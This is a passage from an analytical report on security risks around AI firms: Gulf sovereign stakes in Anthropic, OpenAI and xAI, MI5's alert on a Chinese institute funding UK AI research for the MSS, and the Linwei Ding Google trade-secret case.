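Amodei could not have known this in July 2025. Investors had most recently valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and its competitors were already taking Gulf money. Anthropic's existing cash also doesn't show how much it will need, since Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion and a concurrent private share sale raised another $26 billion, according to the Chinese business outlet 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). With its existing cash, that makes about $240 billion, less than a third of the commitments.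 Revenue has to cover most of the rest. The memo's claim about capital was reasonable when Amodei made it, but Gulf money seems to have been useful to Anthropic rather than decisive.

Amodei was right that the deals would enrich the investors. Varghese reported in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that an MGX spokesperson put the firm's paper gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion on the first day of trading. A few hundred million dollars invested in February could not have grown that much by November. Much of the gain presumably comes from cheaper shares that MGX already held, possibly including some that had belonged to FTX.

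### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI took investment from Abu Dhabi earlier, and none of its leaders is known to have written a memo like Amodei's. MGX joined the October 2024 round that valued the company at $157 billion, as Trends MENA reported, and invested again in 2025 at a $300 billion valuation.

In October 2025, Abu Dhabi's MGX took part in a $6.6 billion purchase of existing OpenAI shares from the company's employees and early investors. Wamda's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale* (2025) pointed out that the sale brought OpenAI no new capital. Of all the Gulf deals, this one came closest to paying AI researchers directly, because they received cash for shares they could not sell on a stock exchange. Nothing suggests that any buyer asked them for anything besides the shares.

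MGX's announcements can make its role look bigger than it was. The firm says it co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in 2026, a description that MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI* repeated. But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the total, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). MGX was one of five co-leads for a portion of about $10 billion, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) had reported a week earlier. That entire portion was about 8% of the round, and MGX shared it with at least seven other investors.

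Elon Musk's xAI has taken money from all three countries. MGX and QIA joined its $20 billion round in January 2026. The next month Humain said it had invested $3 billion just before Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI and Humain's shares became SpaceX shares. Humain and xAI had also agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia.

The table lists the main stakes in the three companies up to the end of November 2026.

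| Date | Investor | Deal | Investor's own amount | Known role or rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ATIC (linked to Mubadala) | Anthropic shares from FTX | Nearly $500 million | Reportedly no votes |
| October 2024 | MGX | OpenAI, $6.6 billion round | Not announced | None announced |
| First half of 2025 | MGX | OpenAI, round at $300 billion valuation | Not announced ("major", in MGX's words) | None announced |
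| September 2025 | QIA | Anthropic, $13 billion round | Not announced | "Significant" investor |
| October 2025 | MGX | OpenAI, $6.6 billion sale by staff and early investors | Not announced | None announced |
| January 2026 | MGX, QIA | xAI, $20 billion round | Not announced | None announced |
| February 2026 | Humain | xAI, same round | $3 billion | Minority holding, now SpaceX shares |
| February 2026 | MGX, QIA | Anthropic, $30 billion round | MGX: reportedly hundreds of millions of dollars | MGX co-led |
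| March 2026 | MGX | OpenAI, $122 billion round | Not announced | One of five co-leads for about $10 billion |
| May 2026 | MGX, QIA | Anthropic, $65 billion round | Not announced | None announced |
| November 2026 | MGX | Anthropic, stock market listing | Not announced | One vote per share |

### What a passive stake gives its owner

CFIUS considers a stake passive if it gives the investor neither control nor any of the rights that let the committee review a minority investment. The Gulf funds' contracts with the three companies are not public, so outsiders cannot check every right the funds hold. They can still infer much from how such investments usually work and from what Anthropic had to disclose before its listing.

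Investors in a private company normally receive its accounts and often its forecasts. MGX could use these to learn what a competitor of G42 spends on computing and how fast its sales are growing. This information is commercially valuable but wouldn't help anyone train a model. Shareholders do not normally receive model weights or training methods.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a sworn statement in his legal dispute with Musk that certain investors had continuing access to confidential information. OpenAI had told them that this access would end if they made non-passive investments in its competitors. MGX has since invested in both Anthropic and xAI. If it was one of the investors with access, OpenAI must either have ended that access or regarded those stakes as passive. A fund that knows the plans of three rivals could pass information from one to another, perhaps unintentionally.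 This seems more likely than a state fund giving secrets to China.

Outside shareholders have little voting power at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, so all the outside shareholders together could not outvote the founders on those matters. The shares that MGX bought in the listing carry one vote each. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors.

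An investor without votes can still have influence if the company will need its money again. Suppose a fund has supplied 10% of each of the last three rounds. If it stays out of the fourth, the company loses that money, and other investors wonder whether the fund knows of a problem. To avoid this, executives may hesitate to criticise the fund's government or turn down a data centre it wants, even if nobody makes a threat. MGX's investments in OpenAI, six by its own count, fit this pattern.

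But the Gulf funds' shares of recent rounds look too small to exert much of this kind of pressure, and American investors have more explicit ways to apply it. Amazon made $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI depend on the company going public or reaching a technological milestone. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to the company's filings, as reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's listing has further weakened the funds' influence because the company can now raise money on the stock market.

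Gulf states have more influence over where data centres are built. MGX was one of the four initial funders of Stargate, OpenAI's American data centre project, in January 2025. Four months later, OpenAI and G42 announced a one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. The UAE had cheap energy, land and a government eager to build, so OpenAI might have gone there without MGX's investment. Still, OpenAI was dealing with the same small group of officials as shareholder, builder and host. MGX also buys data centres elsewhere, including the American operator Aligned, so it may become a landlord to companies in which it owns shares. An AI company can find another investor more easily than it can move a one-gigawatt data centre.

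### Rain AI

American officials did act against one much smaller Gulf stake, in Rain AI, a Californian start-up that was designing chips that imitate some features of the brain. The company hoped the chips would run AI models on far less electricity. Altman had invested in it personally, and in 2022 Aramco's fund Prosperity7 led a $25 million funding round.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review, and that a Silicon Valley firm called Grep VC had bought them. CFIUS does not normally publish its reasons, and nobody has publicly accused Prosperity7 of taking any technology.

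The worry was probably that chip designs could reach China through Saudi Arabia. The US had extended its export controls on advanced AI chips to some Middle Eastern countries that summer. Prosperity7 also invested in China, and in May 2024 the Financial Times reported that it had joined a funding round for Zhipu AI, one of the country's leading model developers. Saudi funds can lawfully make such investments, but it means Prosperity7 had business reasons to be close to companies that American officials did not want to have advanced AI chips.

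QIA and MGX, by contrast, have invested in frontier companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars without any reported order to sell their stakes. The difference may be partly that Rain was small enough for its lead investor to expect close contact with the engineers, and that it made hardware of a kind the US government was already trying to control. It may also be political, since President Trump has courted Gulf investment much more openly than his predecessor did.

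The order meant Rain lost the backer that had led its latest round. By mid-2025 the company was reportedly short of cash and looking for a buyer. Chip start-ups often fail, and there is no way to tell how much the forced sale contributed to Rain's troubles. More start-ups may soon face the same choice. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* that Humain was preparing its own venture fund.

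### Whether the deals are worth it

Supporters of these deals cite the capital itself, but they also argue that the Gulf states will invest in AI whatever American companies do, and that the US is better off if they invest in America than in China. Prosperity7's investment in Zhipu shows that Gulf money can go to Chinese AI companies instead. G42 sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, which shows that a Gulf company can be persuaded to choose the US over China.

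But G42's choice is weaker evidence for Gulf stakes in American companies than it looks. Microsoft was investing in G42, which also wanted American chips and cloud services that Washington could withhold. Buying Anthropic shares doesn't commit a fund to anything on China. A better argument is that such holdings give Abu Dhabi something to lose. MGX's Anthropic shares must be worth more than its $20 billion gain on them, and the US government could freeze them if the UAE passed American technology to Beijing.

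One company's refusal would also achieve little by itself. MGX has backed three competing American developers. It also plans up to three gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French company Mistral and France's state investment bank. If Anthropic had turned MGX away, the money would probably have gone to one of the others.

Critics answer that a company can be responsible for its own choices even if others would make worse ones. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused Anthropic of a double standard. In a May 2026 policy paper, the company urged the US and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments and described at length how China uses AI for censorship and repression, but it did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a "repressive and authoritarian monarchy", owns part of Anthropic.

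Biddle has a point about consistency, but his claim that the company has "seldom publicly acknowledged" the ownership is a little unfair. Anthropic itself named QIA as a significant investor, and the Gulf funds publicise their own part in the rounds. The omission would be more worrying if Anthropic had softened a criticism of the UAE or dropped research that embarrassed the country, but Biddle reports nothing of that kind. However, self-censorship is hard to detect from outside because it leaves no record unless an employee talks.

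How much authoritarian power the deals add depends on what passes to the investor. If only profits do, the effect is probably small. Twenty billion dollars is a great deal of money, but Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds already manage well over a trillion. Critics have said much less about GIC, a Singaporean state fund that co-led Anthropic's May round, so state ownership alone can't be what troubles them. Access to models, chips and people would matter far more to a government that wants to watch its population or build weapons. The public record contains no case of a Gulf fund using a stake in one of the three companies to obtain any of these. (The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi former OpenAI engineer, has no known connection with any investor.)

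The risk of dependence is easier to document, and it comes mainly from data centres in the Gulf. According to Martin, Humain was "hardening" the defences of its data centres in September 2026 because the Iran war threatened the region's infrastructure. A company that relies on computing there is exposed to missile attacks as well as to its host's decisions, and export controls can do little about either once the chips have arrived. It therefore makes sense to be stricter about where computing is located than about who invests, and to allow a Gulf fund a small holding while keeping the most important training runs outside the region.

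Anthropic has lost most of its power to choose its shareholders. Since 19 November 2026, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy its shares, including the Saudi investors it reportedly turned away in 2024.

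## The Chinese institute that MI5 says funded AI research for a spy service

Nearly all university researchers need grants, and sometimes the money comes from an organisation they have never heard of. On 30 September 2026, MI5 issued an "Espionage Alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), also known in English as the China Academy of General Technology (CAGT). According to AsiaOne, MI5 had never before published an alert independently. Its November 2025 warning about Chinese agents posing as headhunters, for instance, went to members of Parliament.

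### What MI5 alleges

MI5's central claim is that CGTRI pays for research to help the MSS spy. MI5 calls the institute's ties to the ministry "very strong", which is weaker than saying that the MSS owns or runs it. But *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) also quotes MI5 referring to projects "funded by MSS via CGTRI", so MI5 evidently regards the money as the ministry's.

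According to MI5, the 100 or more UK-linked academics contributed to projects on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications systems and steganography (hiding information inside something ordinary, such as a picture file). The last two are obviously useful for spying. AI is a much wider field, and MI5 did not say how many of the academics worked on it.

Some press reports claimed more than MI5 did. MI5 said that many academics had acted in good faith and that some may not have known CGTRI was funding their project. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) described all 100 or more academics as contributing "unknowingly". The Guardian, whose report appears in China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), wrote that the institute had given money to 100 or more academics. MI5 said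 only that they had contributed to projects the institute funded, so some may have received no money.

The Guardian also reported that some academics had received Chinese honours as well as research money, and that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence. MI5 has not published that evidence, so outsiders cannot check its claim against CGTRI, though MI5 probably did not make it lightly. The alert was awkward for ministers because the British government was trying to improve relations with Beijing at the time and had approved plans for a very large Chinese embassy in London.

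China's embassy called the allegations fabricated, formally protested to the British government and urged the intelligence agencies to stop "undermining educational exchanges and research co-operation" between the two countries.

### How a grant can reach someone who does not know its source

Spies sometimes invent a collaboration as an excuse to get close to someone. The projects in MI5's alert appear to have been real research, and the money could have travelled by an entirely ordinary route:

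1. CGTRI offers funding for a subject it cares about, perhaps jointly with a respected public funder.
2. A professor at a Chinese university applies and wins the grant, which the university then administers.
3. The professor asks a British colleague to help, for example by improving an algorithm, hosting a doctoral student or writing a paper together.
4. If the British group gets any money, the Chinese university pays it, and the contract names only that university.
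5. The professor reports the results to CGTRI, including whatever the British colleague contributed.

The British academic is most likely to notice CGTRI when the group publishes, because papers usually end with a note thanking the funders. But by then the work is finished, and the Chinese partner may write the note, or leave the institute out of it. CGTRI has a bland name with two English translations, so a search is less likely to turn up anything useful. The Chinese professor may not know who is behind the institute either.

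A spy service can read published papers without funding the research. If it is the funder, it may also receive unpublished code, data and failed experiments, and it learns which foreign researchers are good at the work.

### Two offences

MI5 pointed academics to two sections of the National Security Act 2023, both in force since 20 December 2023. Neither requires the academic to have wanted to help a spy service.

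Section 3 deals with assisting a foreign intelligence service. One version of the offence covers people who intend to assist. For the other, which matters more to academics, prosecutors have to prove two things:

- the person's conduct was likely to give material assistance to a foreign intelligence service in activities that take place in the UK, or in activities abroad that harm the UK's safety or interests;
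- the person knew this was likely, or "ought reasonably to know" it, given the other things they knew.

Providing information, even indirectly, counts as assistance. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The Act has defences for lawyers and for people carrying out public functions or government agreements, but none for academic research as such.

Section 17 of the National Security Act makes it an offence to obtain, accept or keep a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service if the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, where it comes from. A benefit can be money, something that might lead to money, or information, and the Act expressly covers benefits provided through intermediaries. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person did anything in return. The maximum sentence is again 14 years, or 10 for agreeing to accept a benefit that has not yet been received.

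Section 17 has an exception for reasonable payment for goods or services, provided that supplying them is not itself an offence. A government factsheet, *Obtaining a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service* (2025), says the offence is aimed at benefits with "no legitimate basis". A fair research fee would therefore normally be covered by the exception. But if the research breaches section 3, the exception does not apply, and the researcher may have committed offences under both sections.

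Before the alert, an academic who took CGTRI's money could say that nothing public connected the institute with the MSS. *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), published by the British higher education website Wonkhe, argues that anyone doing CGTRI-supported research now ought to know about the link. That is broadly right, but the Act's wording is slightly more favourable to researchers, because a court has to consider what the accused person actually knew. Someone who has read the alert but does not know that CGTRI is behind a partner's grant still lacks the crucial fact. Someone who never saw the alert could also plead ignorance, though less convincingly now that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, has written to the head of every British university.

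On 4 March 2026 police arrested three men under section 3 of the National Security Act on suspicion of assisting a foreign intelligence service, in an investigation relating to China, though an arrest is weaker evidence of an offence than a charge. *The curious section 3 of the new National Security Act*, a legal commentary that discusses the arrests, warns that making prosecution easier through section 3 may come at the expense of clarity and free expression. The lack of clarity is a practical problem for academics because the Act does not define "materially assist", and almost any useful result might help a foreign intelligence service.

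A bill that reached the House of Lords in June 2026 could give them clearer notice. According to UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), some of its offences treat "designated bodies", which can include a state's proxies, much like foreign intelligence services. The Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation's *Note on Receipt of Information* (2026) describes a new offence of taking a material benefit from such a body. The offence is meant mainly for people hostile states pay to commit acts such as sabotage. But if the government designated CGTRI, prosecutors would presumably only have to link a payment to the institute, without proving in court that it works for the MSS.

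### One researcher before and after the alert

Dr Reid, an invented computer scientist at a British university, studies how to detect messages hidden in AI-generated images. In early 2025 a professor in China, whose papers she admires, invites her to join a two-year project. The professor's university pays hers £30,000 for a research assistant. Their first joint paper lists two funders, including the China Academy of General Technology.

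If MI5 is right about the institute, Reid's work may well have helped the MSS, but she has almost certainly committed no offence. She knew the funder's name but nothing that connected it with intelligence work, and her partner was a real professor at a real university. Her position would be worse if the professor had mentioned that "the security people" were keen to see the results, because a court could take that remark into account.

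In October 2026 her university forwards the minister's letter, and Reid recognises the name. If she now sends the professor the next version of her code, she may breach section 3. If she accepts the second year's payment, she may breach section 17, and she can't count on the exception for fair payment. Her university still holds £8,000 of the first year's money, and keeping it could count as retaining a benefit. The Act allows a defence of reasonable excuse for retention, which would probably cover freezing the money while lawyers decide what to do with it. The alert doesn't make her earlier work a crime, because a court would judge that work by what she knew at the time.

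A colleague of Reid's also works with a Chinese university but has never seen a funder's name. After reading MI5's advice, he asks his partner there who is funding the work. A clear, documented answer would put him in a fairly strong position. If the partner avoids the question, the colleague has grounds for suspicion, and a jury might decide that he should have stopped. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* that MI5 suggests anyone who continues with CGTRI-funded research take their own legal advice.

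### The Z.AI founders' project

Three weeks after the alert, Bloomberg reported that four co-founders of Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI and one of China's best-known AI companies, had taken part in a project that CGTRI helped to fund. The four are Li Juanzi, Tang Jie, Xu Bin and Zhang Peng, who is now chief executive. Bloomberg based its findings on a 78-page project report, and EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026) summarises them. The Saudi fund Prosperity7 reportedly invested in the company in 2024.

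The project ran from January 2018 to December 2021 with an approved budget of 2.94 million yuan, about $450,000 at the time. CGTRI shared the cost with the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a government agency and the country's main funder of basic research. The researchers proposed AI systems that would search social media posts for emerging events and find links between people. Li's profile at Tsinghua University lists work from the same years that used several sources of data to analyse people and China-related events, but doesn't mention CGTRI.

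This document, which MI5 did not write, supports part of MI5's account by showing that CGTRI funded AI research that would interest a security service. A foreign colleague could have missed the institute, because seeing the National Natural Science Foundation among the funders would have left little reason to look further. But the evidence linking CGTRI to the MSS still comes only from MI5.

The project is weak evidence against Z.AI. It began before the company was founded in 2019, and the sum is tiny for an AI developer. Bloomberg described what the researchers planned but had no evidence that anyone used the tools. Taking part also does not show that the four knew of any connection with the MSS. MI5 did not mention Z.AI, the founders or the project in its alert. The company and the founders did not reply to Bloomberg's questions, and China's embassy again disputed what MI5 says about CGTRI.

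IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, also funded research on this subject in the 2010s, when it paid university teams to forecast protests from social media and other public data. But it did so under its own name, so the academics could decide whether to work for it. MI5's complaint is that the Chinese institute denied British researchers that choice while working for a service that spies on their country.

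### Two state laboratories and their foreign co-authors

Anyone can study research ties with China from published papers, without access to intelligence. *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a December 2025 report by the business intelligence firm Strategy Risks, looked at two state-backed AI laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). According to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs*, the laboratories published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York charity that campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for Strategy Risks' research.

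The laboratories' links to the state are fairly open. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), the press release for the report, puts Zhejiang Lab's funding from its provincial government at $1.25 billion or more and counts six Chinese military institutes among its partners. Lu Jun, SAIRI's director since 2020, is a senior scientist from CETC, a state-owned electronics group. CETC built a policing system that the authorities used in the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. China denies committing abuses there.

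The researchers counted joint papers and checked the acknowledgements for funders. They found that SAIRI's papers mentioned the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. They also noted that the University of Bath listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner in a programme that had received $13 million from a British public funder.

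A paper's acknowledgements can name a foreign funder even if none of that funder's money went to China. A paper with an American and a Chinese author normally lists both authors' funders, and the American grant may have paid only for the American's share of the work. The press release is headed "U.S. Department of Defense and NIH Funding Reached Chinese Surveillance Partners", but the report itself says that Chinese laboratories rarely receive the grants directly. Its better argument is that these laboratories gain knowledge through co-authorship, and that checks on who receives money overlook this.

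The report is also quick to treat general-purpose methods as surveillance technology. It says techniques from a medical imaging project "can be extended" to identifying people on a large scale, which is true of much of computer vision. It also cites AlphaTracker, which it describes as capable of continuously monitoring individuals in crowded settings. AlphaTracker's developers published it as a tool for tracking laboratory animals. Police might adapt it, but they might also adapt much of the work in the other 8,000 papers, which had no foreign co-authors. A count of joint papers can't show how much the foreign co-authors contributed, and Strategy Risks sells advice on China-related risks, so it has a commercial interest in finding them.

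Readers can look up the joint papers cited in the study, but the papers contain no evidence of spying. MI5 directly alleges support for espionage but publishes nothing that would let readers test the claim. The funding may also have worked differently, since CGTRI paid for projects to which British academics contributed, whereas Western governments supported their own researchers' work with the two laboratories.

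### Who can trace the money

MI5 expects universities to find out who ultimately pays for their Chinese partners' research, but Wonkhe doubts that they can. Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and even with one, universities would struggle to identify the final funder behind an overseas partner. A 2023 law on free speech in universities provides for England's higher education regulator to monitor some overseas funding, but ministers had not brought that part into force when MI5 issued the alert. The monitoring would not have been designed to catch spies, and because it would cover money entering British universities, it would miss a grant that never leaves China.

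MI5 referred universities to the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team and to guidance called Trusted Research. These can help a university decide what to ask a Chinese partner, but the university still depends on the partner to answer truthfully.

Bloomberg's work suggests another approach. A few people who read Chinese could search Chinese project reports and acknowledgements, when these are public, for CGTRI's names on behalf of every British university. This would take much less work than having each research office investigate. It would work best on past projects, though, because CGTRI can now change its name or ask grant-holders not to mention it.

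Only a security service is likely to discover that an obscure institute works for spies. Until this alert, British agencies mostly passed on such concerns in quiet conversations with university leaders, and Wonkhe infers that these conversations had not worked well enough. In early February 2026 MI5 reportedly briefed more than 70 vice-chancellors, the heads of British universities. *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the briefing was about hostile states' attempts at intimidation and censorship, which is a different problem from concealed research funding. The public alert was more useful to an ordinary researcher because it gave a name to search for.

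### Who bears the cost

RUSI's commentary argues that universities currently bear most of the cost of a national security policy, including staff time for checks and lost income if China retaliates. The lost income could be large, because fees from Chinese students supplied about 10% of the revenue of the Russell Group, 24 research-intensive British universities, in 2023–24, or roughly $3.3 billion. The commentary also cites Sheffield Hallam University, which reportedly ordered a professor to stop research on forced labour in Xinjiang after pressure from the Chinese authorities. MSS officers had reportedly visited the university's Shanghai office.

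It proposes that governments tell universities which fields are open for work with China, share intelligence that universities could not gather themselves, and compensate them for losses when China cuts off students or joint projects. To qualify for compensation, universities would have to diversify their funding and check Chinese students and researchers for military links.

Sharing intelligence is the most promising of these ideas, since one name from MI5 can spare dozens of research offices a search that would probably fail. A list of fields open to cooperation would help AI researchers less. In November 2025 the British government named climate and environment, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture as areas for cooperation with China. AI isn't among them, but scientists use it in all four, so a team working with a Chinese hospital to train a model to read medical scans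 could reasonably conclude either that the list covers its work or that it doesn't. Compensation would be expensive, and a government might struggle to tell whether students stayed away because of Beijing or because of the fees.

None of these proposals would do much to help individual researchers. An academic who drops a CGTRI project may lose two years' work and a co-author, and a doctoral student may lose a thesis topic, even though neither did anything wrong. Checks on Chinese students and staff also risk casting suspicion on scientists because of their origins, including many who have never had any connection to CGTRI.

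## Linwei Ding, the Google engineer with a start-up in China

Linwei Ding knowingly copied Google's files, and the hardest question in his case was whom he meant to help. On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted him of trade secret theft and economic espionage, finding that he had stolen the secrets to benefit the Chinese government. Less than seven months later, the judge upheld the theft convictions but acquitted him of economic espionage. Both sides are appealing.

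The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) is the fullest account of what Ding did. It gives the prosecutors' version, but the jury convicted him of all seven thefts described in the indictment.

### What he copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together as one machine, and Ding's job was to help graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company, do this efficiently. This gave him legitimate access to a lot of confidential material about the data centres.

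He began copying it on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He pasted text from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but these PDFs presumably attracted less attention than the original design documents would have.

By the government's count he took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in all, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed trade secrets in only 105 of them. The figure of more than 2,000 pages in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) probably refers to this smaller set. Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories, which covered:

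- Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), the machines and systems that Google builds from them, and the software that divides work among them;
- the machines and systems that Google builds around the GPUs it buys, and the software that connects those;
- a custom network card, the SmartNIC, that moves data quickly between machines, including the design of its chip and its software.

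Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

Expert witnesses for the prosecution said the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer that Google had spent more than ten years building, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The files would not have given anyone a copy of Google's Gemini, because none of the categories includes model weights or the methods for training a particular model. A start-up with the files would also have needed thousands of advanced chips, which American export controls make hard to get in China.

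### A job offer, then his own company

On 13 June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to make software to speed up AI work on GPUs. According to the emails, Rongshu had offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and shares.

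Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 while still a Google employee. From December he took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu, and on 17 April 2023 its chief executive told potential investors that Ding was its chief technology officer.

By 30 May Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was its chief executive. It proposed to develop a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to the chips in a data centre. Prosecutors called Google's version the "brain" of its supercomputers. On 30 May Ding also applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator that has backed American AI companies as well. MiraclePlus accepted Zhisuan, and in November an affiliate agreed to invest in return for 7% of the company.

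Ding pitched to investors at a MiraclePlus conference in Beijing on 24 November. Five days later he sent Zhisuan's group chat a document advertising the company's "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform" (each card is a circuit board carrying an AI chip). According to the document, the company just needed to "replicate and upgrade" that platform and then adapt it to China's conditions. He never told Google about either company.

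In her closing argument, the prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors in China wanted more technical detail. If so, the investors may have asked only ordinary due diligence questions. A founder who has no technology of his own can answer such questions with his employer's technology, and the employer may never have heard of the investors.

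### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told a company investigator on 8 December that he wanted the files as evidence of the work he had done, and that he did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the non-public information he had, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

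Google discovered the rest only after learning, on about 29 December, that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. It cut off his access, reviewed his network activity and found a year of uploads. Camera footage from his building's entrance showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work.

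By then 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google's systems had recorded the transfers all along, but apparently nobody looked at the records until Google learned of the rival business. A false badge scan could also have exposed him, because Google had an automatic alert for employees who seemed to enter a building in one place while logging in from another. The indictment does not mention whether that alert went off.

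The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. Eighteen officers and agents arrived at about six in the morning, broke down the door with a battering ram and pointed guns at him. Agents then questioned him in a car for about three hours without telling him he had a right to remain silent, while his wife and five-year-old son stayed in the house. Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, barred prosecutors from using his answers but allowed them to use what they had found on his devices.

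### What economic espionage requires

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets and did not mention economic espionage. Eleven months later, prosecutors replaced it with an indictment containing seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, one of each for every category of secret.

To prove theft of a trade secret, prosecutors must show that the accused knowingly took it without permission, intended someone other than its owner to profit from it, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. Each count carries up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

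To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the accused intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign state, including any "instrumentality" of its government (roughly, a body the government owns or controls). The benefit need not be economic. The maximum penalty rises to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count.

Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had not disclosed the secrets. Chhabria refused in June 2025, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported. The judge held that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure. He said a benefit can be "reputational, strategic, or tactical", but it must go to the Chinese government, not solely to China as a country or to Ding himself.

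That limit matters for AI because China's government has a plan for its entire AI industry, so anything that strengthens a Chinese AI company arguably advances the plan. If advancing the plan were enough, stealing for any such company would nearly always be espionage.

An engineer who copies chip designs to help a private company in Shanghai commits theft. If she already has a contract to build a computer for the city government and copies the designs to fulfil it, prosecutors have a good case for espionage. If she first thinks of selling to the city six months after stealing the designs, the theft was complete before she had that intention. Ding's case turned out to be most like the last of these.

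### The evidence about the Chinese state

In the indictment, prosecutors used three documents to connect Ding with the Chinese government. At the trial, they also used evidence from September and October 2023 that he wanted to work with state bodies. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, issued after the verdict, says he meant to benefit two government-controlled entities. The table compares the dates with 17 April 2023, the last day of the thefts alleged in the indictment.

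| Evidence | Date | Time after 17 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to work with state bodies | September and October 2023 | 5 to 6 months |
| Slides for staff and potential investors, citing a 2017 notice on AI from the State Council (China's cabinet) and rules from seven government agencies | 17 November 2023 | 7 months |
| Slides containing an application to a talent programme in Shanghai | December 2023 | About 8 months |
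| Internal memo on selling services to government agencies and universities | 14 December 2023 | 8 months |

Ding came closest to stating a patriotic aim in his talent-programme application, where he wrote that his product would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". However, applicants to such programmes naturally claim to be useful to the country, and founders often quote government policy to persuade investors that their market will grow. The memo is stronger evidence because it names state bodies as intended customers. Chhabria had relied on it when he let the charges go to trial, though he had already called the idea that Ding meant to benefit the government rather than himself "dubious".

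Nobody produced evidence that a Chinese official had asked Ding for anything. He approached the talent programme himself, and the people known to have offered him money were a company executive and a start-up investor.

### The trial

Ding's lawyers disputed that the documents were trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), his lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that prosecutors and Google had decided to target him and turn the company's employee rules into criminal law. She said that being a bad employee is not a crime.

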